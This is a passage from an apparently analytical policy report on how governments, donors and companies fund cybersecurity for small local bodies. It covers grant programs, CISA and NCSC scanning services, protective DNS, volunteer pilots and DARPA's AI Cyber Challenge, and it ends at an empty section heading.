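Liability for the misuse of an AI model is harder to establish, because a criminal chose to attack and the model may have worked as its maker intended. In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers of the largest models to take reasonable care to prevent critical harms, including cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that caused at least $500 million in damage. The state's attorney general could have sued developers that failed to do so. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed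 the bill, but even if he had signed it, an attack on one small town would have fallen far below the damage threshold. In 2025, Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced a federal bill, the AI LEAD Act, that would let people sue AI developers for harm caused by defective systems.

### Conditions on contracts and releases

Governments could also write contracts that require an AI company to spend, for example, 1% of the contract's value on engineers for small public bodies. Anthropic's savings estimate implies $1.5 billion of sales, so 1% would be $15 million, enough for 240 hours of repairs at each of 625 utilities. The agency could withhold payment if the company didn't send the engineers. Under the False Claims Act, a contractor that lies about its work can owe three times the government's loss.

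But the company might raise its price by 1%, in which case taxpayers would fund the engineers without any legislature having voted for the expense. The condition also wouldn't apply to companies that don't sell to the government. Nobody appears to have proposed adding such a condition to the federal purchasing agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic.

A regulator could set conditions on a model's release only if it had the legal power to approve models before they go on sale. The FCC used its power over mergers this way in 2011, when it approved Comcast's purchase of NBCUniversal on the condition that Comcast offer cheap internet service to low-income families. An AI regulator could make similar demands before a company released a model with strong hacking skills. Existing law is much milder. California's SB 53, signed in 2025, requires developers of frontier models to publish safety plans and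 report serious incidents, but not to pay for anyone's defense. No bill appears to make release conditional on developers helping small public bodies.

The timing of a release condition also fits the need poorly. A company might launch three models in one year and none in the next, but the technician has flaws to fix every year.

### Who would end up paying, and who would escape?

AI companies would probably pass a levy on to their customers, as telephone carriers do. At 1%, it would add only 20 cents to a $20 monthly subscription and $10 to the example utility's yearly bill of $1,000. Congress could exempt public bodies so that towns didn't pay for their own help. If customers bore the whole charge, the levy would still raise the money, but it would be a tax on using AI, and its supporters couldn't present it as a way of making AI companies pay for the risks they create.

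Open-weight models are a more serious problem for some of these laws. Their developers publish the files, so anyone can run them privately, including attackers in countries that ignore American courts. Liability for misuse and conditions on release would therefore burden the companies whose models attackers can most easily replace. A levy doesn't depend on which model the attacker used. It could apply to every company that sells AI in the United States, including foreign companies and cloud companies that charge for running open models. Customers who ran a model on their own computers would pay nothing, though few would go to that trouble to save 1%. Rules for insecure products can also reach foreign manufacturers, because a government can stop the sale of products that break the rules.

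Obligations can also protect large companies from smaller rivals. Suppose a duty to supply required a support desk that cost $5 million a year. That would be 0.05% of revenue for a company with sales of $10 billion, but 10% for one with sales of $50 million. The duty might also help large companies win customers, as free credits do. A 1% levy that exempted the first $100 million of sales would instead favor the small company, which would pay nothing while the large one paid $99 million.

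The last difficulty is tracing an attack to a model. Nobody has established whether AI played any part in the July attacks on water systems, so a town that had to prove which company's model the attackers used would probably have recovered nothing. Courts have occasionally relaxed that requirement. In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), women harmed by a drug their mothers had taken during pregnancy couldn't tell which company had made the pills. California's Supreme Court allowed them to sue the main manufacturers and made each one liable in proportion to its share of the market.

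That solution would suit AI poorly. The pills were practically identical, while AI models differ greatly in what they will help an attacker do, and a free model has no sales from which to calculate a market share. A levy doesn't require anyone to identify the attackers' model. Neither does a claim against the maker of an insecure controller, because the town still has the controller and can show the court its factory password.

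## Do subsidized security services reach the bodies that need them?

Once a levy or an appropriation has provided the money, someone has to spend it on systems that detect intruders and people who respond to them. The funder can give each town cash and leave it to choose, buy and run a security product. Or the funder can hire a security firm to monitor and protect many towns at once, at little or no charge to them.

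Monitoring is far cheaper when many towns share one firm. A week has 168 hours, so keeping one analyst on duty at all times takes about five people, allowing for vacations. If each costs $120,000 a year in pay and benefits, the total is $600,000, more than ten times the example utility's whole security budget. Split among 500 utilities, that is $1,200 each. The analysts would need software that filters out most false alarms, and better AI should let them cover more utilities and lower the price further.

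A service also saves the technician paperwork compared with a cash grant. Suppose a grant takes 60 hours for the application, vendors' quotes, a contract and progress reports. That is 12 weeks of the technician's spare time, enough to fix ten flaws. Signing up for a service that the funder has already bought might take one afternoon, plus the installation.

Cash is more flexible than subsidized services. A town can spend it on a contractor or a new controller, while a monitoring firm often reports a problem and leaves the town to fix it. A county with good security staff may also know its needs better than a distant funder does. Services therefore suit the smallest bodies best, provided someone also pays for the repairs.

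### A billion dollars, by way of the states

The State and Local Cybersecurity Grant Program, the main federal subsidy of this kind, mixes the two approaches. Congress created it in 2021 and authorized $1 billion over four years. Only states and tribes can apply, under the law reproduced in Counsel Stack's *State and Local Cybersecurity Grant Program*. According to GAO's *DHS Implemented a Grant Program* (2025), a state must pass on at least 80% of its award to local governments, with a quarter reserved for rural areas. If the local governments agree, the state can buy services for them instead of giving them money.

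This leaves most of the paperwork to state governments, which have the staff to do it. SC Media's *State and local governments request $300 million for cybersecurity grants* (2026) credits the 80% rule with prompting many states to adopt "whole-of-state" strategies, which extend state help to local governments, universities and private companies.

Not all local officials like having federal grants pass through the states. At a 2025 hearing covered by Government Technology, Alan Fuller, Utah's chief information officer, praised the arrangement for building trust and letting states help counties install new tools. Kevin Kramer, a Louisville council member speaking for the National League of Cities, said the "one-size-fits-all pass-through model limits efficiency" and wanted big cities to be able to apply to Washington directly. Both may be right, since Louisville can manage a federal grant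 but a rural township usually can't.

The formula favors small states, though not necessarily small towns. The 50 states, the District of Columbia and Puerto Rico each get at least 1% of every year's money, and four smaller territories get 0.25% each, so these minimums account for 53% of the total. A village in Wyoming shares its state's award with far fewer communities than a similar village in Texas does. The law also required CISA to study a formula based on risk. The study was due in September 2024, but CISA hadn't delivered it when GAO reported the following April.

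### Two years to spend $172 million

The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) announced the program in September 2022 and runs it through CISA and the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA). By August 1, 2024, DHS had paid about $172 million to 33 of the 56 eligible states and territories. That was 29% of the $600 million Congress had authorized for the first two years.

Much of the delay came from legally required planning. Each state had to form a committee and write a plan with 16 elements for CISA to check. DHS let states apply before they had chosen any projects, but it held back the money until they did. GAO examined seven applicants closely, and none had progress to report for 2023.

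A state that plans first is less likely to pay for dozens of products that don't work together. States also have four years to spend each award, and GAO's count is more than two years old, so the total is probably much higher today. But the schools and libraries pilot was also slow to make its first awards, and a town that needs protection this winter can't count on a new federal grant.

Even state governments found it hard to apply for the federal grants. Eight of the nine state and territorial agencies GAO interviewed described problems such as inexperienced grant staff. One agency lost the specialist who filed its applications, and FEMA's system allowed only one person per applicant to submit them. The nine agencies had agreed to be interviewed, so they may not be typical. Towns that apply to their state for a share of the money have even fewer staff to spare. *These federal grants could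 help shore up your cyberdefences* (Murakami, 2023) cites an earlier GAO report that found smaller governments were likely to lack anyone with expertise in grant writing.

### What towns had to contribute

Congress raised the required local contribution every year, presumably so that states and towns would gradually take over the cost. The last column applies each year's rate to the example utility's full budget.

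| Fiscal year | Authorized | Local share of costs | Share of a $56,855 budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | $200 million | 10% | $5,686 |
| 2023 | $400 million | 20% | $11,371 |
| 2024 | $300 million | 30% | $17,057 |
| 2025 | $100 million | 40% | $22,742 |

A state can pay the contribution on a town's behalf, and DHS can waive it in cases of hardship. But six of the nine agencies told GAO they had trouble with the contribution. One couldn't meet even the 10% rate and got waivers two years in a row. An official from another said smaller communities struggled to take part because they couldn't pay their share, while larger ones could absorb it. The contribution requirement therefore tended to exclude the places with the strongest claim to help.

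It also makes grants for small purchases hardly worth applying for. MS-ISAC membership and the cheapest monitoring cost the example utility $2,845 a year. A grant that left the utility paying 40% would save it $1,707. If the paperwork takes 60 hours, the town saves about $28 for each hour the technician spends on it, but would have to pay a contractor $100 an hour for the repairs the technician didn't do in that time. A state that buys the service for every town has to fill in the forms only once.

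### What the states bought

GAO sorted the 839 projects by purpose. The averages below come from dividing its totals.

| Purpose | Projects | Total | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several purposes combined | 333 | $75 million | $225,000 |
| New equipment and software | 187 | $22 million | $118,000 |
| Monitoring | 43 | $22 million | $512,000 |
| Risk assessments | 94 | $20 million | $213,000 |
| Training | 69 | $15 million | $217,000 |
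| Cybersecurity contractors | 34 | $8 million | $235,000 |
| Safer logins | 43 | $4 million | $93,000 |
| Everything else | 36 | $7 million | $184,000 |

Monitoring received about 13% of the money, and probably more, since some combined projects may include it. Monitoring projects were also the largest on average, perhaps because states were buying for many bodies at once.

The risk assessments may help a small town less. Several states planned to scan municipal networks regularly and recommend fixes for the worst flaws, but a technician who already has 40 flaws to fix gains little from a longer list. States spent less than half as much on contractors as on assessments, and some of those contractors were hired to help with planning.

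One project suggests that shared purchases can be cheap. It covers 178 school districts with 190,000 students and is one of three projects that together cost about $600,000. Even if it used the whole sum, it cost less than $3,400 per district.

GAO concluded that DHS had followed the law in choosing whom to fund, but it did not test whether the projects prevented any attacks or count the towns they protected. DHS told Congress in 2024 that the program had produced a first baseline of state and local security. The baseline relies on governments' self-assessments, and a town with no security staff may not know its weaknesses well enough to report them.

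### Waiting for renewal

The State and Local Cybersecurity Grant Program's authority to make new grants lapsed in September 2025. Quinlan (2026), in *Restoring State and Local Cybersecurity Grant Program tops NASCIO's congressional priorities*, reports that the House advanced the PILLAR Act, which would continue the program through 2033, but that the bill stalled in the Senate. In June 2026 a coalition of state and local associations asked the Senate for $300 million for one year. Quinlan calls that roughly the program's yearly average, although $1 billion over four years is $250 million a year.

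The November elections improved the program's chances of renewal. Democrats won both chambers, and Bennie Thompson, who is in line to chair the House Homeland Security Committee, promised to extend it, according to *What Democratic control of Congress means for cybersecurity* (Starks, 2026). *States to Congress* (StateTech Magazine, 2026) reports that technology officials from Florida, New York and Tennessee are also pressing for renewal, so support comes from both parties' states. But the new Congress doesn't meet until January, and any bill the current one leaves unfinished will have to start again. DHS has funding only until December 11.

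States can still spend what remains of their earlier awards, and they may now use it for MS-ISAC membership, according to the Center for Internet Security's *Federal Cybersecurity Grant Funding Available for MS-ISAC Membership and Services*. It is harder to sustain a monitoring contract after the award that funds it runs out, which worried seven of the nine agencies even before the lapse. One official told GAO that small municipalities might have to choose between cybersecurity and paving roads. Another state sensibly required applicants to explain in advance how they would keep their projects going, but that requirement doesn't give towns the money to do so.

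A firewall bought with a grant keeps working for some years after the grant ends, but monitoring stops when the payments stop. Temporary funding therefore suits equipment better than services, even though small public bodies probably need the services more.

### New York buys for its counties

New York State supplements federal grants with its own money. In 2022 it set aside $30 million for shared security services and offered its counties free software from the security firm CrowdStrike that monitors computers for signs of intrusion. The state negotiates and pays for one contract, so counties don't need a grant writer or local funding.

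New York has 57 counties outside New York City, so $30 million comes to about $526,000 for each. At $72 per computer, the Center for Internet Security's highest price for monitoring, that would cover about 7,300 computers per county for a year, far more than a rural county owns. If a state is willing to pay this much, price shouldn't prevent any county from having its office computers monitored.

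Some of the money pays for protection that counties would have bought anyway. If half of them already had similar software, the state is spending about $1.05 million per newly protected county. The counties that already had it still benefit because they can spend the savings on something else, and the state's analysts can see attacks across many counties at once. But a state that wants the most protection per dollar should enroll the unprotected counties first.

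The larger gap in coverage is below the county level. Software on a county's office computers does not protect a village water plant with its own network. To reach the example utility, a state would have to extend the contract to towns and utilities, add network sensors, and send someone to install them.

### Monitoring paid for by donors and vendors

Charities and security companies have started to fill that gap for water utilities. DEF CON Franklin, a group of volunteer security experts, runs the Water Watch Center with the National Rural Water Association and the University of Chicago's Cyber Policy Initiative. Utilities that serve fewer than 10,000 people are eligible. Five firms provide the monitoring, and Greig reports that they have agreed to share information about threats and patches. What one firm learns from an attack on a client could help protect the other clients.

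It is unclear how many utilities the center protects. MATR's *Free Cybersecurity Support Now Available for Rural Water Utilities* (2026) reports that utilities in 26 states are receiving support, and that more than 100 utilities "have expressed interest in or are already benefiting from" it. The number receiving support could be as low as 26, one per state. Even 100 would be about 0.2% of the systems small enough to qualify.

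Donations are unlikely to cover the rest. At the Center for Internet Security's prices, monitoring 25 office computers at each of 45,000 small water systems would cost $81 million a year. A network sensor at each system, which is closer to what a water plant needs, would add about $610 million. A bulk contract would be cheaper, and many of these systems have fewer than 25 computers, but the total would still be far more than most charities could afford. DEF CON Franklin is looking for philanthropic grants, and its founder told Geller that the federal government will ultimately have to step in.

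The Community Cyber Resilience Foundation, which opened in October, offers each utility more. The consulting firm Accenture, the industrial security firm Dragos and the SANS Institute, a training organization, are together investing $10 million in it. Up to 500 water, electric and gas utilities will get Dragos's tools, which identify the devices on a plant's network and suggest ways to address their flaws. Accenture will install and configure the tools and provide continuing support, and SANS will train the staff.

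If all 500 places are filled, the investment comes to $20,000 per utility. That would pay for about 18 months of network monitoring at the sensor price in the example budget. The founders have set no time limit on participation, so they will need to keep adding money or supply their own products at well below the market price. They hope to expand and say that other companies are interested.

Any American utility with less than $100 million in yearly revenue can apply, and the founders say that covers 97% of all utilities. A utility with $90 million in revenue and its own security team would qualify alongside the station near Aliquippa, and would probably submit a stronger application.

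### The White House pilots

The Trump administration's pilots also depend on companies that volunteer. The first is Project Watershed 250 in Texas, overseen by Texas Cyber Command, a state agency set up in 2025, and the Office of the National Cyber Director, which advises the president. The office has planned several more for different industries. A dozen companies appeared at the August launch, according to *'Watershed 250' test program in Texas looks to private sector* (Starks, 2026). *Trump administration tests cyber and AI tools to secure Texas water systems* (Sabin, 2026) lists 13, including Microsoft, Google and Dragos.

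The services include AI tools, assessments and red teaming, in which friendly experts attack a system to find its weaknesses. They also include "hands‑on remediation support", according to Texas Cyber Command's *Texas to Lead Project Watershed 250 Cybersecurity Pilot* (2026). Remediation support is the most valuable of these services for a small utility.

It is also the hardest to provide widely. Texas has more than 7,400 public water systems. If each needed the 240 hours of repairs in the example budget, fixing them all within six months would take about 1,700 engineers working full time. A hundred systems would need about 23 engineers, which 13 large companies could realistically lend. The launch announcement didn't include a target or the number of participants. Utilities must email the agency to take part, so those that have never heard of the pilot will miss it.

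The second pilot, Project Lifeline 250, began in South Carolina in late October. It connects rural hospitals with companies that provide free services for six months (Starks, 2026, *National cyber director rolls out latest pilot in South Carolina*). *Newberry Hospital Chosen for Free Federal Cybersecurity Pilot Program* (Greenville Business Magazine, 2026) names one participant at the launch, a hospital in Newberry. One hospital is a reasonable start for a trial, but far from a program for the state's rural hospitals.

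Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, said the government would "find out what works" in the Texas pilot and then expand it. Planners of a national program would need to know whether utilities will keep using the tools once the companies start to charge, but six months is too short to learn that. Critics also object that the pilot has no significant budget. Companies may donate services to a hundred utilities in return for publicity and possible customers, but few could afford to do so for 45,000.

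### Bills that would buy AI for local bodies

In September, Representative Josh Gottheimer introduced the AI Cyber Defense Act, which would give a similar program public money. CISA would run a pilot that buys frontier models, offers them free to operators of critical infrastructure, and provides technical help. The proposal is separate from the administration's Texas pilot. The bill has sponsors from both parties and would authorize $100 million from 2027 to 2031, according to *After water attacks, Capitol Hill offers its own proposal* (Starks, 2026). Nonprofit, publicly owned, rural and small operators would have priority. Congress would still have to appropriate the money in separate legislation.

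Tokens, the units of text by which AI companies bill their customers, account for less than 2% of the example utility's budget. Gottheimer's argument that local communities can't pay for the "AI tokens" they need for patching is therefore wrong for that utility. The pilot's effect would depend on how CISA divided about $20 million a year between models and people.

| How CISA might spend $20 million a year | Utilities helped each year |
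|---|---|
| All on model use, at $1,000 each | 20,000 |
| Half on model use and half on repairs, for the same utilities | 417 |
| All on repairs, at $24,000 each | 833 |

In the middle row, $10 million of repairs would cover at most about 417 utilities. Those utilities would need only about $400,000 worth of model use, so about $9.6 million of the money for model use would go unspent. To give each utility both repairs and model use, CISA would have to spend about 96% of the money on repairs, which would cover 800 utilities. Reaching 20,000 utilities would look most impressive to the public, but most of them would have a list of flaws and nobody to fix them. The bill says participants should be able to "remediate" vulnerabilities, so CISA could justify spending most of the money on technical help.

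A Senate bill for schools also offers little money for the number of districts it would serve. SC Media's *Senate bill proposes new cybersecurity resources for K-12 schools* (2026) reports that it would provide $20 million over two years for an information exchange, a registry of attacks, and protective services supplied directly to schools. If all the money went to services, each of the country's roughly 13,000 school districts would get about $770 a year, enough to monitor ten computers.

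*A Grant Program to Enhance State and Local Government AI Capacity*, a memo from the Federation of American Scientists, a science policy organization, proposes spending more on fewer places. It asks for $55 million over three years for projects in ten states, with cybersecurity as one of three permitted subjects. It also proposes two useful changes to the existing grant program. States could use their existing leadership bodies instead of forming new committees, which should help projects start sooner. They would also have to report what happened after each project went into use.

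### Europe pays for rescuers in advance

The European Union subsidizes help after serious cyberattacks through its Cybersecurity Reserve, a group of private firms signed up in advance. The Cyber Solidarity Act created the reserve in 2025, and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, runs it with €36 million over three years. If responding to attacks doesn't use up the hours the EU has bought, the firms can spend the rest on prevention, such as testing a hospital's defenses.

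After a large attack, many victims look for the same few experts at once, and a small town is unlikely to outbid a bank. The town also has no time to collect quotes while its pumps are stopped. Paying for a reserve in advance solves both problems, because the contract and price are already agreed and the firm's reliability has already been checked.

But a town can't request the reserve's help directly. National authorities have to make the request, and only for significant or large-scale incidents. A 90-minute pump failure like the one in Braham would probably not qualify. The budget is also small. If a serious response costs €200,000, €12 million a year pays for 60 of them across the EU's 27 members. The July attacks in the United States alone targeted more than 100 water systems.

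A reserve can't replace monitoring, because somebody has to notice the attack before anyone can call for help. American states could combine the two by adding a fixed number of emergency hours to a monitoring contract. The firm that raised the alarm could then also send someone, and it would already know the network.

### Sign-ups and stopped intruders

The American programs differ greatly in size and in how long their money will last.

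| Program | Who pays | Numbers reported | How long the money lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| State and Local Cybersecurity Grant Program | Federal government, with a local share of 10% to 40% | 839 projects in 33 states and territories by August 2024 | No renewal since September 2025; four years to spend each award |
| Water Watch Center | Donors | More than 100 utilities interested or enrolled, in 26 states | As long as donations continue |
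| Community Cyber Resilience Foundation | Accenture, Dragos and SANS | Up to 500 places | No time limit, but only $10 million so far |
| Project Watershed 250 | Volunteer companies, with government staff | None at launch | Until about the end of February 2027 |
| Project Lifeline 250 | Volunteer companies, with government staff | One hospital named at launch | Until about late April 2027 |
| AI Cyber Defense Act | Federal government, if Congress passes and funds it | None | Through 2031 |

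The new programs are still tiny. If every place in the foundation went to a small water system, and every utility that has shown interest in the Water Watch Center got its service, they would cover about 600 of the 45,000 systems, or 1.3%. The federal grants were large enough to do much more, but we can't tell from GAO's figures how many small bodies they protected. A state that buys for everyone has the best chance of reaching bodies that would never apply, because it already deals with every county and can employ installers. Poorer states would need federal money every year to do this.

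All the published numbers for these programs measure activity, such as projects approved, places offered, states covered and utilities that expressed interest. The baseline from the federal grants is the closest to a measured result, but it only describes where governments started. It is too early to expect more from the pilots, but the grant program has had four years to produce results.

Counting attacks wouldn't quickly show whether monitoring works either. If a utility has a 10% chance of a serious attack each year and monitoring halves that chance, the expected number of attacks in a year is five among 100 monitored utilities and ten among 100 unmonitored ones. Chance alone could easily produce or hide a difference of that size.

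Staged break-ins would give an answer sooner. The Texas pilot already offers red teaming, so its experts could make harmless intrusions into the office networks of 30 enrolled utilities and, with their permission, 30 that are waiting to join. They would choose the hours at random, including nights and weekends, and measure how long each utility took to shut the intruder out. Attackers using ARTEX have gained privileged access in under three hours, so a good service would have to shut them out faster than that. If the alarm went off within minutes but nobody acted on it until Monday morning, the next money should pay for someone to be on call.

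## What can security tools run by government do, and what can they not?

A monitoring firm needs more analysts as it takes on more towns, but some defenses cost almost the same for ten towns as for ten thousand. Examples include a program that scans the public internet for exposed controllers and a shared list of malicious websites to block. Governments already run both kinds of tools and offer them free to public bodies.

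### One scanner for 90,000 governments

Suppose a national scanner costs $3 million a year for software and staff, plus $20 for each body it scans. Each body's share is F/n + c, where F is the fixed cost, n is the number of bodies and c is the cost of adding one body. The table compares the scanner with a repair service that has the same fixed cost but also spends $24,000 on each body, which is the cost of repairs in the example budget.

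| Bodies served | Scanning, cost per body | Repairs, cost per body |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | $30,020 | $54,000 |
| 1,000 | $3,020 | $27,000 |
| 10,000 | $320 | $24,300 |
| 90,000 | $53 | $24,033 |

Scanning the systems of every local government in the country would cost $4.8 million a year, and repairing them all would cost almost $2.2 billion. Providing these services centrally makes scanning far cheaper per town but hardly changes the cost of repairs.

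The same costs are also a reason to make the scan free. A company with 10,000 customers would have to charge an average of $320 to cover its costs. A village that thought the scan was worth $100 would decline it at that price, even though adding the village would cost only $20. The company could charge villages less, but its other customers would then have to cover more of the $3 million.

Governments also have legal powers that companies lack. A scan that finds a controller on a cellular modem may identify only the phone company. Since 2021, CISA has been able to subpoena an internet provider for the customer's name and contact details if a vulnerable device appears to belong to critical infrastructure. A private firm that found the same controller might have no way to learn which town to contact.

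### What CISA's scans find

A body signs up for CISA's free vulnerability scanning by email and lists its public internet addresses. CISA's software contacts each address, records which services answer, and checks them against known flaws. The body gets a weekly report, and an earlier warning if something is urgent.

Help Net Security's *CISA review makes the case for eliminating vulnerability classes* (2026) describes CISA's study of fiscal years 2024 and 2025, which found that most compromises came from opportunistic criminals who scanned the internet for known flaws. A defender who runs the same scan first and fixes what it finds can remove many of their targets.

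But the scanner stays outside the network and doesn't try to log in. The Congressional Research Service's *Cybersecurity of the Municipal Water Sector* (2025) lists problems that EPA identified at water systems in 2024, including unchanged default passwords, a single login for the whole staff, and former employees who still had access. The scan might show an exposed login page, but it would find none of these three problems. It would also miss any controller whose address the utility forgot to list.

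By August 2024, CISA was scanning almost 7,800 critical infrastructure organizations. Even if all of them had been local governments, that would have been less than 9% of the country's total.

The trade publication Cybersecurity Dive reports that, among flaws attackers were known to be using, these organizations' repair times and number of open cases fell over two years by 50% for critical flaws and 25% for the next most serious group. It is unknown how much of this improvement the scans caused, because the organizations had volunteered and some would have improved anyway. Software vendors also install more updates automatically than they used to.

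New members can also distort an average. If 1,000 bodies have four such flaws each, and 1,000 better-run bodies join with one each, the average falls from 4 to 2.5 even though nobody has fixed anything. CISA's *Cybersecurity Performance Goals* avoided this problem in an earlier analysis by tracking nearly 3,500 organizations that had all enrolled before April 2022, but it had no unscanned group to compare them with.

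Some of the best evidence comes from a 2023 pilot in which CISA looked for devices with flaws that ransomware gangs commonly use and warned the owners, whether or not they had enrolled. It sent 1,754 warnings and later found that owners had patched, shielded or disconnected 852 of the devices, or 49%, while the rest stayed exposed. Some owners would have acted without a warning, so the warnings themselves led to fewer than 852 fixes.

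CISA could test at little cost how much a call from a person increases repairs. It would still email every recipient, but would also phone some chosen at random and compare repair rates between the two groups.

### Fewer people behind the scanner

CISA now lacks staff to make calls. Nearly 1,000 employees, about a third of the staff, have left or lost their jobs since Trump returned to office, according to The Record's *Lawmakers call for investigation into impact of CISA staffing cuts*. Axios' *How Trump 2.0 has shaped and shrunk the top U.S. cyber agency* (2026) reports that the agency's capacity to hunt for intruders also shrank.

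In September 2026, CISA stopped offering six free cybersecurity assessments because of concerns about workload (Geller, 2026, *CISA scraps 6 free cybersecurity assessments for critical infrastructure operators*). Regional staff had carried them out. The assessments covered matters such as supply chains, security controls, and readiness for ransomware (Healey, 2026, *CISA, Market Failures, and the End of Free Cyber Assessments*). Healey criticizes the decision but wants something better than the old assessments to replace them.

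The automated scans were not among the six. This fits the cost calculation, since an agency short of people will try to keep the services that need the fewest. But the scans are worth less with fewer advisers, because a lone technician who receives a list of flaws has one fewer person to ask which to fix first.

The administration's budget request for fiscal 2027 would go further, cutting $386 million and 867 positions from CISA, according to Cybersecurity Dive. Of those positions, 301 were already vacant, and 2,865 employees would remain. CISA would lose 71 of the field advisers who help local governments and utilities, and gain 53 state coordinators, most of them junior. It would also do up to 240 fewer penetration tests, in which experts try to break into a system with the owner's permission. That cut of about 60% would leave roughly 160 tests for the whole country. It would save $19.3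 million, or about $80,000 per test, which shows how quickly costs rise when a service needs experts for each client.

Congress may not agree to the cuts. House appropriators advanced a bill that would give CISA about $400 million more than the White House requested, which is slightly more than the proposed cut, but the full House had not voted on it by late August, according to Circuit Magazine. CISA reportedly wants to hire more than 300 people for critical roles (SecurityWeek). It has also begun a yearlong review of its services (DiMolfetta, 2026, *CISA plans service review, sharper focus on critical infrastructure threats*). A town therefore can't be sure which free services will exist in late 2027.

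It is not yet clear how much the cuts at CISA have affected its work. In August, Democratic members of Congress asked GAO to examine this (Office of Rep. Walkinshaw, 2026). Until GAO answers, the best evidence is what local officials say. Election officials warned in September that the cuts had weakened relationships and left smaller jurisdictions with fewer resources, and some said the help CISA was now offering had come too late to prepare for the midterms (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Renewed CISA support comes too late for midterm prep*).

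### Blocking a bad address for everyone

Scanning leaves the repair to the town, but a government can also provide protection that works without a repair. When a clerk clicks a link, the clerk's computer looks up the website's address in the Domain Name System (DNS), the internet's address book. A protective DNS service checks the name against a list of malicious sites and blocks the connection if it finds a match. The town only has to change a network setting once. When analysts add a site to the list, the service blocks it for every member within minutes.

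This works against fake login pages and against malicious software that connects to its operator's server for instructions. It wouldn't have helped in the attack near Aliquippa, which didn't require anyone to click on anything.

CISA already provided protective DNS to federal agencies, and in 2023 it began a pilot for water utilities, schools and health care (*Piloting New Ground*). According to a 2025 factsheet, CISA offers shared security services to high-risk organizations in five sectors, including water and health care but not schools. CISA warns in the factsheet that these services depend on yearly funding from Congress. The 2027 budget request would stop development of this program.

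The published results are hard to interpret. CISA says it blocked 371 million malicious connections across critical infrastructure in 2025, according to Ribeiro's *CISA 2025 Year in Review focuses on driving security and resilience*. But an infected computer that tries to reach the attacker's server once a minute produces 525,600 blocked connections a year, so about 700 of them could account for the total. It would be more useful to know how many organizations had an infected computer and how quickly they cleaned it.

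### Britain's free tools, and why two of them closed

Britain has offered central tools for longer and to more kinds of public body. The NCSC started most of the services in its Active Cyber Defence program in 2017 and aimed them mainly at the public sector, including local councils.

| Tool | What it does | Who has to act | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protective DNS | Blocks known malicious sites | The NCSC and its contractors, after a one-time set-up | Running |
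| Web Check | Looks for common flaws in a body's websites | The body | Retired March 31, 2026 |
| Mail Check | Checks settings that stop criminals from forging a body's email address | The body | Retired March 31, 2026 |
| Early Warning | Tells a body when its addresses show signs of attack or infection | The body | Running |
| Suspicious Email Reporting Service | Collects scam emails from the public and gets the linked sites removed | The NCSC and the companies that host the sites | Running |

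The reporting service has one of the clearest published results. NCSC's *Active Cyber Defence The 6th Year* credits reports to the service with the removal of more than 72,000 malicious web addresses in 2022, on average within six hours. A small council benefits from each removal without installing anything or even knowing that someone was using a fake site against its residents, though many people can still click on a link in six hours.

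The NCSC closed Web Check and Mail Check as a matter of policy. *Introducing Active Cyber Defence 2.0*, by Whitehouse and Ellison, said in 2024 that the agency would provide only what the market could not, and would try to hand most successful new services to another part of government or to a company within three years. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Set to Retire Web Check and Mail Check Tools* quotes the agency as saying that closing the two would free resources for new work.

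The rule is reasonable for an intelligence agency with few experts, since many companies can check a website. But the market may not serve the smallest bodies. At the prices in the scanner example, a company that charged everyone $320 would have plenty of customers, but the village would not buy. A government that closes a free tool because companies sell one should check whether small bodies will buy the commercial tool, or buy it for them.

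Even after the closures, the NCSC sends some alerts through Early Warning and a service called DNS Check, according to Red Sift's *A guide to NCSC Mail Check and Web Check changes*. A council can also buy a commercial product, and by the time of the closures another part of the British government was running a larger scanner. *Active Cyber Defence* (Powar, 2026) therefore overstates the loss when it says that thousands of public bodies lost "all visibility" into their email security overnight. Powar runs Red Sift, which sells a replacement.

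That scanner, the Vulnerability Monitoring Service, covers local authorities as well as ministries and health bodies, according to Martin's *After years of government cyber trouble, UK turns to automated scanning*. It continuously checks 6,000 public bodies for about 1,000 kinds of flaw, sends each body specific instructions, and tracks the flaw until somebody fixes it. The figures below come from *Government cuts cyber-attack fix times by 84%*, a UK government press release from February 2026.

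| Kind of flaw | Median days to fix, before | Median days to fix, after | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domain-related | 50 | 8 | 84% |
| Other | 53 | 32 | 40% |

Clear instructions seem to help most when the repair is easy. The 84% in the title applies only to domain-related flaws, such as an error in the record that directs visitors to a council's website. Someone can often correct such a record in minutes without switching anything off. The improvement was less than half as large for the other group, which probably includes more flaws that need a software update, with a backup and perhaps an outage.

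These are also before-and-after figures, and the government doesn't say how fast similar bodies outside the service improved. They are more persuasive than CISA's in one way, because a fall from 50 days to 8 is too large to be mostly a general trend. But half of the domain-related flaws still took more than 8 days to fix, and half of the others took more than 32 days.

The service also finds few flaws at each body. It resolves around 400 confirmed flaws a month, or 4,800 a year, which is fewer than one per body scanned. The example utility had 40 flaws, most of them in places an outside scan can't reach.

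### AI tools from a Pentagon contest

The US government has funded the development of AI tools that anyone can use to find and fix flaws in software. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) ran the AI Cyber Challenge from 2023 to 2025. The seven finalist teams built systems that searched large open-source programs for flaws and wrote patches without human help. The organizers planted flaws in the programs so they could grade the results.

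In the August 2025 final, the systems found 54 planted flaws and patched 43 of them. They also found 18 real flaws that the organizers had not planted, and supplied patches for 11. The average cost was $152 for each assignment to search a program or a recent change to it, not for each confirmed flaw. That is less than the cost of two hours of the example contractor's time. AI models have improved a great deal since then, so the same systems would probably do better with today's models.

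Four teams published their systems as open-source software on the day of the results, and DARPA said the other three would follow. DARPA and its counterpart for health research also set aside $1.4 million in prizes for teams that got the technology into software used in critical infrastructure. The published systems aren't entirely free to use, because somebody has to pay for the commercial AI models they rely on.

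No town or small utility appears to have reported using one of these systems. The systems need source code, so the right users are controller manufacturers and the volunteers who maintain open-source programs. Help Net Security reports that 41.5% of the entries in CISA's catalog of exploited flaws come from kinds of coding error that have been among the most common nearly every year since 2019. Automated tools should be good at finding such familiar mistakes before a product goes on sale.

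A public agency could pay to run the tools on software that many small bodies share. This would be good value because one patch helps every user, but installing the patch could cost far more than producing it. Suppose a task costing $152 produced a patch for a controller used at 1,000 utilities. If each installation took six hours, the work would take 6,000 hours and cost $600,000 at $100 an hour.

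### University students on watch in Texas

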